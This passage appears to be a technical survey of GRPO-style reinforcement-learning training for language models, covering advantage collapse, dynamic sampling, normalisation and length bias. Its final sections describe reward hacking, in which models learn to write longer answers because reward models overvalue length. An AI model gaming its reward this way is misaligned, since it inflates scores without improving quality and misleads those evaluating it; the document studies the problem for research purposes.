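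Aphale and Liu explain the result as a cycle. Long fine-tuning lowers entropy, so the answers in a group become nearly identical and earn the same reward. The gradient then vanishes, and the policy stagnates and decays further. During GRPO, the version fine-tuned for one pass had 4.3 times the entropy of the version fine-tuned for 5.8 passes at step 10, and 12.3 times at step 400. In one seed, the longest-trained version's pass@1 fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200. At 2.0%, the formula implies that 85% of groups would have zero variance, but this share is calculated rather than counted.

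They repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which started with a pass@1 of 35% to 41%, far above the 8.3% at which half of all groups of eight have equal rewards. All four versions they trained improved slightly, to a pass@10 of 84% to 88%. The formula gives 1.5% to 3.2% as the share of groups with equal rewards, but this is too low because it uses the average success rate, and some problems are much harder than others. Before GRPO, pass@10 was about 85%, so ten attempts all failed about 15% of the time. Eight attempts all fail at least as often as ten, so the share should be at least about 15%.

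The cycle does not fully explain why accuracy dropped from 8.5% to 2.0%, because a missing gradient by itself leaves the policy unchanged. Aphale and Liu attribute the drop to leftover optimiser momentum and weight decay, but they did not test either. They also measured entropy only at the point where the answer begins, so their measurements don't show that whole answers had become alike.

One of their attempted fixes is also evidence against the explanation. They repeated the longest fine-tuning with label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability to every other token in the vocabulary. This raised pass@1 before GRPO to 60%. At that rate, the formula predicts that under 2% of groups will have zero variance, yet pass@10 never exceeded 21.4% during GRPO. Something other than equal rewards must have made that run fail, at least at the start. A KL penalty did not help either, though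 they tried only one strength and one seed.

### The Advantage Collapse Rate

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposes tracking the Advantage Collapse Rate (ACR), the share of zero-variance groups in each batch. This needs no extra computation because GRPO already calculates the standard deviation of every group.

They trained six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 500 mathematics problems using groups of eight. Under GRPO, the average share of equal-reward groups ranged from 28% for the largest model to 45% for the smallest. They had chosen problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 30% to 50% of the time, and for those success rates the formula gives a share of 1% to 6%. When they trained that same model, the share was 40%, with 24.8% of groups all wrong and 15.2% all correct. Choosing problems of medium difficulty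 beforehand did not keep the share low, either because the model's success rates moved quickly towards 0 and 1 or because the original estimates were off.

The ratio of all-wrong to all-correct groups depends on the task and the stage of training. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trained models to operate phone apps, the low-variance groups after training mostly had mean rewards near 1.

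To find out whether the rate predicts the outcome, He, Sun and colleagues ran 245 combinations of model size, problem difficulty and group size. The average ACR over the first 100 steps had a correlation of −0.785 with final accuracy on MATH-500 and explained 62% of its variance. The fitted line was

$$\text{final accuracy} = 51.4 - 29.6 \times \text{ACR}$$

with accuracy in percent, so a rate 10 points higher goes with an accuracy about 3 points lower. Part of this correlation probably reflects the mix of models. Larger models tend to have both lower rates and higher accuracy, and they would be more accurate even if zero-variance groups did no harm. A practitioner who has already chosen a model needs to know how well the rate predicts the outcome for that model, and the pooled figure doesn't answer that.

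#### Repairing groups with made-up rewards

Their fix, AVSPO (Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization), adds made-up rewards to a zero-variance group before computing its mean and standard deviation. For example, adding 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 to eight correct answers lowers the mean to 0.83 and gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.62. For eight wrong answers, the method would add 0.1, 0.075, 0.05 and 0.025, giving each an advantage of −0.62. The made-up rewards are much smaller in the second case, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels their scale.

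AVSPO gives all the real answers in such a group the same advantage, which reinforces them all if they are correct and penalises them all if they are wrong. He, Sun and colleagues prove that the average update raises the chance of success. But for a problem the model almost never solves, this average is close to zero because nearly everything the model might write is wrong, so most of the update is noise. Uniform rewards lowered entropy in Huang and colleagues' experiments, so AVSPO could speed up entropy collapse.

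AVSPO raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks by about 4 to 6 points compared with GRPO, but the GRPO baseline is suspiciously weak, so the gain may not carry over to a set-up that works properly. GRPO lowered the GSM8K score of all six models, for instance from 86.3% to 65.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and five of the six still scored below their starting point with AVSPO.

### Dynamic sampling

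DAPO's dynamic sampling discards zero-variance groups and keeps sampling new prompts until mixed groups fill the batch. *DAPO* reports that the share of all-correct prompts keeps growing during training, so without the filter each batch would contain fewer and fewer useful prompts. Dynamic sampling was the last technique added to DAPO, and it produced the largest gain.

If a share $z$ of groups has equal rewards, dynamic sampling must try $1/(1-z)$ prompts on average for each one it keeps. For problems with a 90% success rate, that is 1.76 prompts with groups of eight and 1.23 with groups of 16. He, Sun and colleagues measured 1.8 times the usual amount of generation when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with dynamic sampling. MATH accuracy was 65.0% with GRPO, 67.1% when they dropped equal-reward groups without replacing them, and 68.3% with dynamic sampling, which replaces them. The standard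 deviations were 1.3 to 1.6 points over three seeds, so the gain from replacing the dropped groups could be chance.

*DAPO* argues that the extra samples barely affect total training time, because its system already has to wait for the longest answers in each round and the model reached the same score in fewer steps. The first reason is weaker if the processors are already fully occupied or if the sampler needs a second round to fill the batch.

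#### Whether the filter distorts the gradient

With RLOO advantages, dynamic sampling is roughly equivalent to using a larger batch, with the same balance between easy and hard problems. The advantages can look biased if only the groups that pass the filter are counted. For a problem with a 90% success rate, a correct answer's RLOO advantage averages 0.10 over all groups of eight but 0.19 over mixed ones. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that such a bias exists once zero-variance groups are excluded, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales it without removing it. But a problem with a 90% success rate passes the filter only 57% of the time, and its average contribution when it passes is 1.76 times its average over all groups, so the two effects cancel over many prompts.

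*Learning from Hard Prompts* raises a related objection. It shows that filtering multiplies the average advantage of a correct answer by $1/(1-p^{G-1})$ and that of a wrong answer by $1/(1-(1-p)^{G-1})$. At a success rate of $p = 0.1$ and a group size of $G = 8$, these factors are 1.00 and 1.92. The paper concludes that the model learns to avoid the wrong answers it has seen rather than use the rare correct ones.

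The factors are right, but the conclusion does not follow from them. Advantages in every group sum to zero, so the total push towards correct answers always equals the total push away from wrong ones. Filtering raises both totals by the same factor, 1.76 in this example. The averages per answer differ only because the discarded groups contained many wrong answers and almost no correct ones, all with zero advantage.

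The paper's remedy may still be useful. It doubles the advantage of correct answers when fewer than half of the group is correct. With Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, it beat the best of GRPO, DAPO and another variant by about 5 points in average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. These gains suggest that giving rare correct answers extra weight helps, whether or not dynamic sampling undervalues them.

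#### What discarding all-wrong prompts gives up

All-wrong prompts are the hardest ones in the batch. RLOO and GRPO get no gradient from them, so filtering them out loses none, but it doesn't help the model solve them either. An alternative is to use the extra samples on the same problem. At a success rate of 2%, the chance of at least one correct answer is 15% with eight samples and 73% with 64. A group with both correct and wrong answers gives the algorithm a comparison to learn from, though 64 answers per prompt is eight times as much sampling.

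He, Sun and colleagues found some evidence that all-wrong groups are worth using. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five seeds, applying AVSPO only to all-wrong groups raised MATH-500 accuracy from 58.6% to 63.2%, while applying it only to all-correct groups raised accuracy to 60.8%. The doubts about their baseline apply here too.

### How the standard deviation changes a question's weight

A group with just one odd answer out does produce a gradient, and GRPO magnifies it more than any other. With rewards of 0 and 1, a group in which a share $p$ of the answers is correct has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by it multiplies the question's weight by

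$$w(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

RLOO has no such factor. Liu and colleagues call the effect a question-level difficulty bias, because very easy or very hard questions get extra weight. The extra weight doesn't mean that these questions dominate training. The table shows the multiplier for groups of 16 and the total push, which is the sum of the advantages' absolute values.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Multiplier | Total push without the division | Total push with it |
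|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| 4 or 12 | 2.3 | 6.0 | 13.9 |
| 1 or 15 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| 0 or 16 | – | 0 | 0 |

A question that the model answers correctly half the time has the largest total push, whether or not the advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division reduces the ratio of its push to that of a question with one correct answer in 16 from 4.3 to 2.1.

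*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the same effect as a change of objective. With large groups, Dr. GRPO raises the average success rate $p$, and GRPO raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whose derivative is exactly $w(p)$. Under GRPO, raising the success rate on one question from 1% to 2% therefore counts about four times as much as raising it on another from 50% to 51%. Whether this is a fault depends on the developer's goal. A benchmark average counts both improvements equally, but a developer who wants progress on hard problems may prefer GRPO's weighting.

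### Removing or keeping the division

Liu and colleagues argue that division by the standard deviation does not belong in the gradient of expected reward. They also note that reinforcement learning usually normalises advantages over a whole batch, which treats all questions alike. Their experiments do not isolate the effect of removing this division, because Dr. GRPO also removes the division by answer length. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) removed only the standard deviation, which raised Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score for expressing its uncertainty faithfully by 0.06 on average.

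The argument for removing the division by the standard deviation is strongest when rewards are noisy. Suppose eight answers are equally good and a reward model's scores differ only by random errors of about 0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation turns those errors into advantages of about 1, as large as those from a real difference in quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved the quality and variety of answers when training with a reward model, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. *Part I* (2025) found similar results with and without the division where the spread of rewards stayed high, and excessively large updates where the spread became very small.

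Removing the division also shrinks the updates. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that advantages can shrink by a factor of nearly 3 with groups of eight and up to 10 with groups of 64 to 128. Comparing training with and without the division at the same learning rate may therefore partly measure the effect of update size.

The best evidence for keeping the division comes from training with more than one reward. *GDPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Averaged over five runs, GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time and had an accuracy of 30.2%. Without the division, it never produced the correct format, although accuracy fell only slightly, to 29.3%. The paper's own method, which normalises each reward separately before adding them, did better than standard GRPO on both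 measures, with 81% correct format and 32.8% accuracy. This suggests that several rewards need a common scale, but that dividing their sum by its standard deviation within each group is not the only way to provide one.

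## Length growth caused by how the loss is averaged

GRPO also divides by the length of each answer, which can make answers longer even when the reward ignores length. A verifier gives a wrong answer a reward of 0 whether it is 200 or 2,000 tokens long. The loss can still treat the two answers differently because it turns one advantage per answer into an update for every token.

### Three ways to average

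Let $\ell_i$ be the sum of the loss terms of all the tokens in answer $i$, where each term is the part in curly brackets in the GRPO formula. GRPO divides each answer's sum by the answer's length and then averages over the answers:

$$\frac{1}{G} \left( \frac{\ell_1}{|o_1|} + \dots + \frac{\ell_G}{|o_G|} \right)$$

DAPO adds up the sums of the whole group and divides by the group's total number of tokens (some software does this for a whole batch):

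$$\frac{\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_G}{|o_1| + \dots + |o_G|}$$

Dr. GRPO divides by a constant $C$ that stays the same throughout training, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed in an answer:

$$\frac{\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_G}{G \, C}$$

In this example, a group of four answers has two correct and two wrong, and each pair has one answer of 200 tokens and one of 2,000. GRPO's advantages are 1 for the correct answers and −1 for the wrong ones. The table shows how strongly each rule lowers the probability of the tokens in the two wrong answers. It uses the same advantages for all three rules, sets $C$ to 3,000 and omits the shared factor $1/G$.

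| Averaging rule | Push on each token, 200-token answer | Push on each token, 2,000-token answer | Total push, 200-token answer | Total push, 2,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per answer (GRPO) | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 1 | 1 |
| Over all tokens (DAPO) | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.18 | 1.82 |
| By a constant (Dr. GRPO) | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.07 | 0.67 |

Under GRPO, each token of the long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty that each token of the short one gets. The other two rules weight all tokens equally, so the long answer's total penalty is ten times the short one's. Equal weighting matches the REINFORCE gradient, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. Dividing by a constant changes only the size of that gradient.

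DAPO's rule still has a small length effect, because the token total it divides by includes the answer's own tokens. If the other 15 answers in a group of 16 average 1,000 tokens, the total is 15,200 with a 200-token answer and 17,000 with a 2,000-token one. The push per token is therefore 12% larger for the shorter answer, whereas under GRPO it is ten times as large.

### What the division by length favours

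Suppose the model solves a problem half the time and the group is large. Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantage is 0.5 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. Dividing the loss by the answer's length then has the same average effect as using plain REINFORCE with the reward

$$r(o) = \frac{R - 0.5}{|o|}$$

A 200-token answer receives a reward of 0.0025 if it is correct and −0.0025 if it is wrong, while a 2,000-token answer receives 0.00025 or −0.00025. Training therefore favours longer answers among the wrong ones and shorter answers among the correct ones. Lengthening a wrong answer from 200 to 2,000 tokens raises this reward by 0.00225, while correcting a wrong 2,000-token answer without changing its length raises it by only 0.0005.

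This pressure exists only in groups with both correct and wrong answers, since the advantages in all other groups are zero.

*R²PO* (2026) reports lengths that fit the predicted pattern. After 100 steps of GRPO, the average length of wrong answers to 100 GSM8K problems had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while that of correct answers stayed at 212. This is weak evidence, because a 5% change on such a small sample could be chance, and the set of problems the model gets wrong also changes during training.

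In an indirect test reported in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained two reasoning models with GRPO, using only wrong answers in some runs and only correct ones in others. They then limited answers to 8,192 tokens during testing, which should hurt a model more if its answers are longer. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 5.3 points after training on wrong answers and 3.8 after training on correct ones. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 3.9 and 1.3 points. Mu and colleagues take this as a sign that correct answers help a model fit its training conditions. Longer answers after training on wrong ones would produce the same result. Mu and colleagues acknowledge the length bias but report that their findings hold despite it.

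The same division can also make outputs too short. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes training a vision model on crowded images, where listing more objects takes more tokens. Early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to have a positive advantage. GRPO's averaging gave the tokens in these shorter outputs extra weight and pushed the model towards listing fewer objects, so the developers switched to Dr. GRPO's rule.

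### Dr. GRPO's experiments

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH training set. They tested the trained models on five mathematics benchmarks (AIME 2024, AMC, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench). At first, answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's answers kept growing, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On the benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and the paper reports that Dr. GRPO maintained reasoning performance.

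They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, both as released and after extra pretraining on mathematical text. Dr. GRPO raised the released model's average score on the five benchmarks from 3.3% to only 6.8%. For the model given two rounds of extra pretraining, the second on questions joined to their answers, it raised the score from 0.1% to 20.7%. When they compared the two methods on Llama, accuracy and length rose together under GRPO, but Dr. GRPO avoided much of the growth in length. Someone who saw only the GRPO curves could conclude that the model was learning to reason at length.

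Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to rarely solved questions, which tend to get long answers, so removing it might account for some of the difference in length.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, come closer to isolating the effect of the averaging rule. They compared averaging per answer with averaging over all tokens, and divided by the standard deviation in both cases. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, averaging per answer made training unstable, and wrong answers became much longer than correct ones. DRPO, which also divides by answer length, had the same problem.

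Averaging per answer caused no such instability on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Nohara and colleagues attribute this to the model's answers to the same prompt varying less in length. At the start of training, the standard deviation of those lengths was 110% of the mean for the base model and 45% for the distilled one, which had already learned to write long answers. When answers in a group have similar lengths, dividing by length gives them similar weights. The averaging rule should therefore matter most for base models, which often give both very short and very long answers to the same prompt.

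### The same division in PPO code

PPO's formula sums over tokens without dividing by answer length, but Liu and colleagues found this division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. The division was there even before GRPO was published. They suspect that developers carried it over from pretraining, where every training example has the same number of tokens, so the divisor is constant.

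Answers also lengthened when other groups trained with PPO, but this is weaker evidence that length growth reflects learned reasoning than it first seemed. Two of the projects that reported it, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, used code with the same length bias as GRPO, so their results don't show that the growth is independent of GRPO's formula.

### DAPO's token-level loss

*DAPO* also criticises GRPO's averaging, but for partly different reasons. It argues that tokens in long, high-quality answers count for too little, so the model learns the reasoning in them more slowly. It also argues that GRPO too weakly penalises the gibberish and repetition often found in very long answers, and reports that this led to an unhealthy increase in both entropy and length. Mu and colleagues cite earlier work that likewise found most overlong answers to be wrong or endlessly repetitive.

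The rise in entropy fits the earlier finding that penalising unlikely tokens lowers entropy. If gibberish contains many unlikely tokens, a weak penalty on it would lower entropy less than a strong one.

DAPO's token-level loss makes the penalty on a long wrong answer proportional to its length. It also gives long correct answers more total weight, so it is not meant only to shorten answers. With this loss, entropy and length rose more steadily, but the AIME 2024 score rose by only one point. *DAPO* names training stability and healthier length growth as the main benefits.

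A failed replication by Nohara and colleagues supports the idea that penalties on long wrong answers help limit length. They tested GFPO (Group Filtered Policy Optimization), which is supposed to shorten answers by sampling 16 per prompt and training only on the shortest eight. On both models, answers became longer than with DAPO's loss and no length control, especially late in training. They suggest that the filter also removes long wrong answers, so the model never learns to avoid them.

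#### Conflicting advice on averaging

*What Broke & Why* gives the opposite advice. If answers grow while accuracy stays flat, it recommends switching from token averaging to per-answer averaging, and it says Dr. GRPO was designed to remove the bias of token averaging. It has the two methods reversed. The guide argues that a long wrong answer spreads its penalty thinly over many tokens, which happens under per-answer averaging. The guide's advice to check which rule the training software uses is still sound, given what Liu and colleagues found in the PPO code.

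*Balanced Aggregation* (2026) criticises both rules. Under token averaging, correct and wrong answers exert equal total push only if their average lengths are equal. If the wrong answers are twice as long on average, their total push is twice as large. Per-answer averaging restores the balance, but only by giving every answer the same weight regardless of length. The imbalance under token averaging is not a fault if the goal is to raise expected reward, because the gradient of expected reward contains it too.

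### Whether correct answers have to be longer

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CLIFF* that GRPO makes answers longer only if the correct answers in a group are longer than the wrong ones, so a model cannot gain anything from extra length alone. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' conclusion.

Their proof starts from the end marker. An answer that ends by itself contains $|o_i| - 1$ tokens that continue the text and one token that ends it. Raising the probability of the continuing tokens makes the model less likely to stop, and raising the probability of the end marker makes it more likely to stop. If each token of answer $i$ has weight $w_i$ in the loss, the net push towards longer answers is

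$$\Phi = \sum_{i=1}^{G} w_i A_i \big( (|o_i| - 1) - 1 \big)$$

When all tokens have the same weight, the constant terms cancel because the advantages in a group sum to zero. Leaving out the shared weight, this gives

$$\Phi = \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i |o_i| = G \sigma \, (L_{\text{correct}} - L_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and the two $L$s are average lengths. Answers therefore grow only if the correct ones are longer on average.

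The proof assumes DAPO's token averaging. Han and colleagues call their objective GRPO, but their formula divides by the total number of tokens in the group, and they say in a footnote that they use DAPO's rule. Dr. GRPO's constant also gives all tokens equal weight, so the result applies there too. With GRPO's original rule, $w_i$ is $1/|o_i|$, and the same calculation gives

$$\Phi = -2 \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

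This is positive if the average of $1/|o_i|$ is higher among the wrong answers than among the correct ones. A few very short wrong answers can be enough, even when the wrong answers are longer on average. Suppose a group has two correct answers of 1,000 tokens each and two wrong answers of 200 and 2,000 tokens, which average 1,100. With advantages of 1 and −1, the equal-weight formula gives −200 (shorter answers), while the per-answer formula gives +0.007 (longer answers). The short wrong answer has by far the largest penalty per token, so the update mainly teaches the model not to stop after 200 tokens.

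Han and colleagues' claim is therefore correct for the rule they use but wrong for GRPO as *DeepSeekMath* defined it. The formula is a simplification because it counts every continuing token equally, even though the model would almost never stop mid-sentence. But the natural policy gradient gives the same two conditions to first order. The proof also assumes that every answer ends by itself. Answers that reach the length limit have no end marker, and Han and colleagues point out that these usually count as wrong, which pushes length down.

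#### Rewarding the correct part of a wrong answer

Cliff, the training method in the paper, changes the condition for growth. It uses a second model to find the first mistake in each wrong answer and gives the tokens before it a higher advantage than those after it. A parameter $\lambda$ sets how much extra credit the correct part gets. If $\rho$ is the average length of correct answers divided by that of wrong ones, $\bar{s}$ the average share of a wrong answer that comes before the first mistake, and $\mu$ the success rate, answers grow when

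$$\rho > 1 - \bar{s} \left( 1 + \lambda \, \frac{1 - \mu}{\mu} \right)$$

When $\bar{s}$ and $\mu$ are both one half, length grows at $\lambda = 0$ if correct answers are at least half as long as wrong ones. At $\lambda = 1$ the threshold is zero, so length always grows. The model can then collect more credit by writing more correct but unnecessary steps before it makes a mistake.

In the experiments, answers averaged 1,279 tokens with GRPO, 1,506 with Cliff at $\lambda = 0$, 1,481 at 0.5 and 1,959 at 1. Apart from the small dip at 0.5, the lengths follow the order the formula predicts. Average accuracy was 61.7% with GRPO and 65.7%, 64.7% and 64.0% with Cliff at $\lambda = 0$, 0.5 and 1. Some of the extra length evidently came with better results, but the Cliff setting with the longest answers was the least accurate of the three.

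### Artefact or learned reasoning

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, is the best-known case of length growth. Its answers became steadily longer during training, and many researchers saw this as a sign that it was learning to check and correct its own work. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO's length bias may have contributed. They compared R1-Zero with its base model on 500 MATH questions, excluding answers that hit the length limit.

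| Average length in characters | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 621 | 4,965 |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 |

Wrong answers were 67% longer than correct ones in the base model and 65% longer in R1-Zero, while both kinds of answer became about eight times as long. The predicted bias, which favours long wrong answers and short correct ones, should have widened the gap, so something else probably caused most of the growth. However, these figures leave out truncated answers, which are the longest, and many of those may have been wrong.

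Liu and colleagues suggest that wrong answers are longer because hard questions require more reasoning and also cause more mistakes. Wrong answers can therefore be longer on average even if they are shorter on each question. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time, using 600 tokens for correct answers and 500 for wrong ones. It answers a hard question correctly 10% of the time, using 2,200 tokens for correct answers and 2,000 for wrong ones. Correct answers are longer on each question, but across both questions they average 760 tokens, while wrong ones average 1,850.

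Han and colleagues' condition compares answers to the same question, so R1-Zero's averages cannot show whether the condition held during its training. The averages are consistent with the model writing more because longer attempts at a given question succeeded more often.

Runs without the bias provide the stronger evidence that training itself can favour longer reasoning. Answers still grew longer under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising, although its loss doesn't favour long wrong answers. Length also kept increasing with DAPO's token-level loss. In Liu and colleagues' GRPO run, averaging per answer explains the growth that came with higher reward much less well than the further growth after the reward's rise had slowed.

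Even when the reward causes the growth, longer responses don't necessarily contain better reasoning. *DAPO* reports that its model almost never checked or revised its steps early in training but did so later. Liu and colleagues found that nearly all the base models they examined, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, already reflected on their work in this way before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did so more often. They sampled 100 new answers to each question on which R1-Zero had reflected in at least one of eight attempts. For nearly half of these questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without it. They add that reflection may still have helped the model explore during training.

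### Length collapse in GSPO

GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) is a later variant of GRPO that computes one importance ratio for each whole answer. Like GRPO, it divides each answer's gradient by its length, but answers can become shorter during GSPO training. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two losses on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that takes images and text as input, under otherwise identical settings. Answers became longer with GRPO and steadily shorter with GSPO.

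They attribute the difference to clipping. GSPO clips whole answers, so it discards many more tokens than GRPO does. With a higher upper bound, as in DAPO's Clip-Higher, it discards more wrong answers than correct ones. Correct answers then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the short ones among them.

Liu, Yin and colleagues consider the length bias fairly unimportant in GRPO itself, because correct and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. They also claim that high accuracy makes answers shorter and low accuracy makes them longer. Without clipping, this doesn't follow, because the advantages in each group sum to zero at any success rate. The success rate therefore affects how strongly the update pushes on length, but not in which direction.

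The correction, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's loss by that answer's length, which cancels the division by length. The LUSPO paper compares it with GSPO on a 7-billion-parameter base model and on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters for each token.

| Model and method | Average answer length in tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
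| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Liu, Yin and colleagues' own experiments with images cast doubt on their view that the longer answers are a sign of greater ability and make harder problems solvable. GSPO's answers shrank when they trained only on ViRL39K, a set of questions about images, and grew when they added DAPO's mathematics problems, which need more reasoning. But GSPO's average score on six benchmarks was 43.6% in both cases. LUSPO scored 45.6% without the added problems and 45.9% with them. Its lead over GSPO was therefore about as large when GSPO's answers grew as when they shrank, which suggests that on this model the lead had little to do with preventing the collapse in length. The comparison is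 imperfect because the added problems could have affected the scores in other ways.

### The most accurate length

Training without GRPO's length bias can still produce answers that are too long. Nohara and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics, using various penalties to obtain versions with different average lengths. They also trained one of the models on programming. Accuracy often rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. The best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with answers of about 6,600 tokens. The version trained with token averaging and no penalty scored 19.5% with answers of over 12,000 tokens.

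The decline does not seem to come from cutting answers off at the length limit. The pattern remained when the researchers doubled that limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens for one of the models. It also remained when they compared versions that had used the same amount of computing time, so the shorter answers did not do worse simply because those runs had processed less text.

When the researchers sampled many answers to each problem, the most common answer was correct more often as length increased, even where the accuracy of single answers stalled or fell. At the same time, more of the individual answers disagreed with the most common one. A system that samples many answers and takes a majority vote can therefore benefit from more length than one that gives each user a single answer.

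The best length also depends on the problems. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics benchmarks, two models were still improving at the greatest lengths tested. From the shortest to the longest version, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 27.4% to 35.6% and Qwen3-4B-Base from 13.3% to 21.5%. Qwen3-4B-Base did best on AIME 2025 at the same long answer lengths that lowered its score on AIME 2024.

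## Length growth caused by the reward

When longer answers earn more reward than their quality deserves, training makes answers longer, and changing how the loss is averaged does not prevent this. The problem is called length hacking. RLOO does not prevent it either, because its gradient is an unbiased estimate of how to increase the reward it is given, even when that reward is flawed.

Suppose a reward model's score is the answer's quality $Q_i$ plus a small bonus $c$ for every token, so that $R_i = Q_i + c\,|o_i|$. The RLOO advantage then has two parts:

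$$A_i = \Big( Q_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} Q_j \Big) + c \, \Big( |o_i| - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} |o_j| \Big)$$

If all the answers in a group are equally good, the first bracket is zero and length alone determines which answers become more likely. For example, let $c$ be 0.001 and take two answers of quality 1, one with 200 tokens and one with 400. Their rewards are 1.2 and 1.4, so the advantages are −0.2 and 0.2. The longer answer would get the higher reward even if its quality were only 0.9. The effect continues as answers grow. Once they average 400 tokens, an answer of 450 tokens still gets a higher reward than an equally good one of 350.

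GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify a small bonus just as it magnifies noise in the reward. If $c$ were ten times smaller, the RLOO advantages in the example would shrink to −0.02 and 0.02, but GRPO's would still be −1 and 1.

### Early evidence from human-preference training

Length hacking is a special case of over-optimisation, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured in a synthetic setting. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human judges, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As a policy trained against one of the smaller models, its gold score first rose and then fell. The curve fitted

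$$R_{\text{gold}} = d \, (a - b \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and training beyond that point makes the answers worse by the gold model's standard. More preference data for the smaller models led to higher gold scores.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined length in Llama-7B models trained with PPO on three datasets. On WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. The researchers then compared rewards only between answers of similar length. Improvements at a given length accounted for 2% of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, 27% on the dialogue dataset RLCD and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange.

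They also replaced the reward model with a reward for getting close to a target length. Models trained this way beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, against 58% and 63% for models trained with the learned reward models. The judges were language models, which may be biased toward long answers, but that bias can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than the length-trained models wrote, yet won only 48% and 52% of comparisons.

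On WebGPT, balancing the preference data by length lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13. It also lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, so the model had apparently learned little about quality apart from length.

Training directly on preference pairs, as DPO does, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that correcting for length did not reduce over-optimisation in this kind of training and might have made it worse.

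### Length bias in current reward models

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, still calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. For example, in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on chat prompts for 400 steps, using the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The average answer on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

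The score also rose, from 77.2 to 90.6, but Li and colleagues used a version that does not correct for length. On AlpacaEval, where their scores do correct for length, Qwen3-8B improved only from 50.2 to 53.5, and the smaller Qwen3-4B dropped from 40.1 to 33.9 while its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens.

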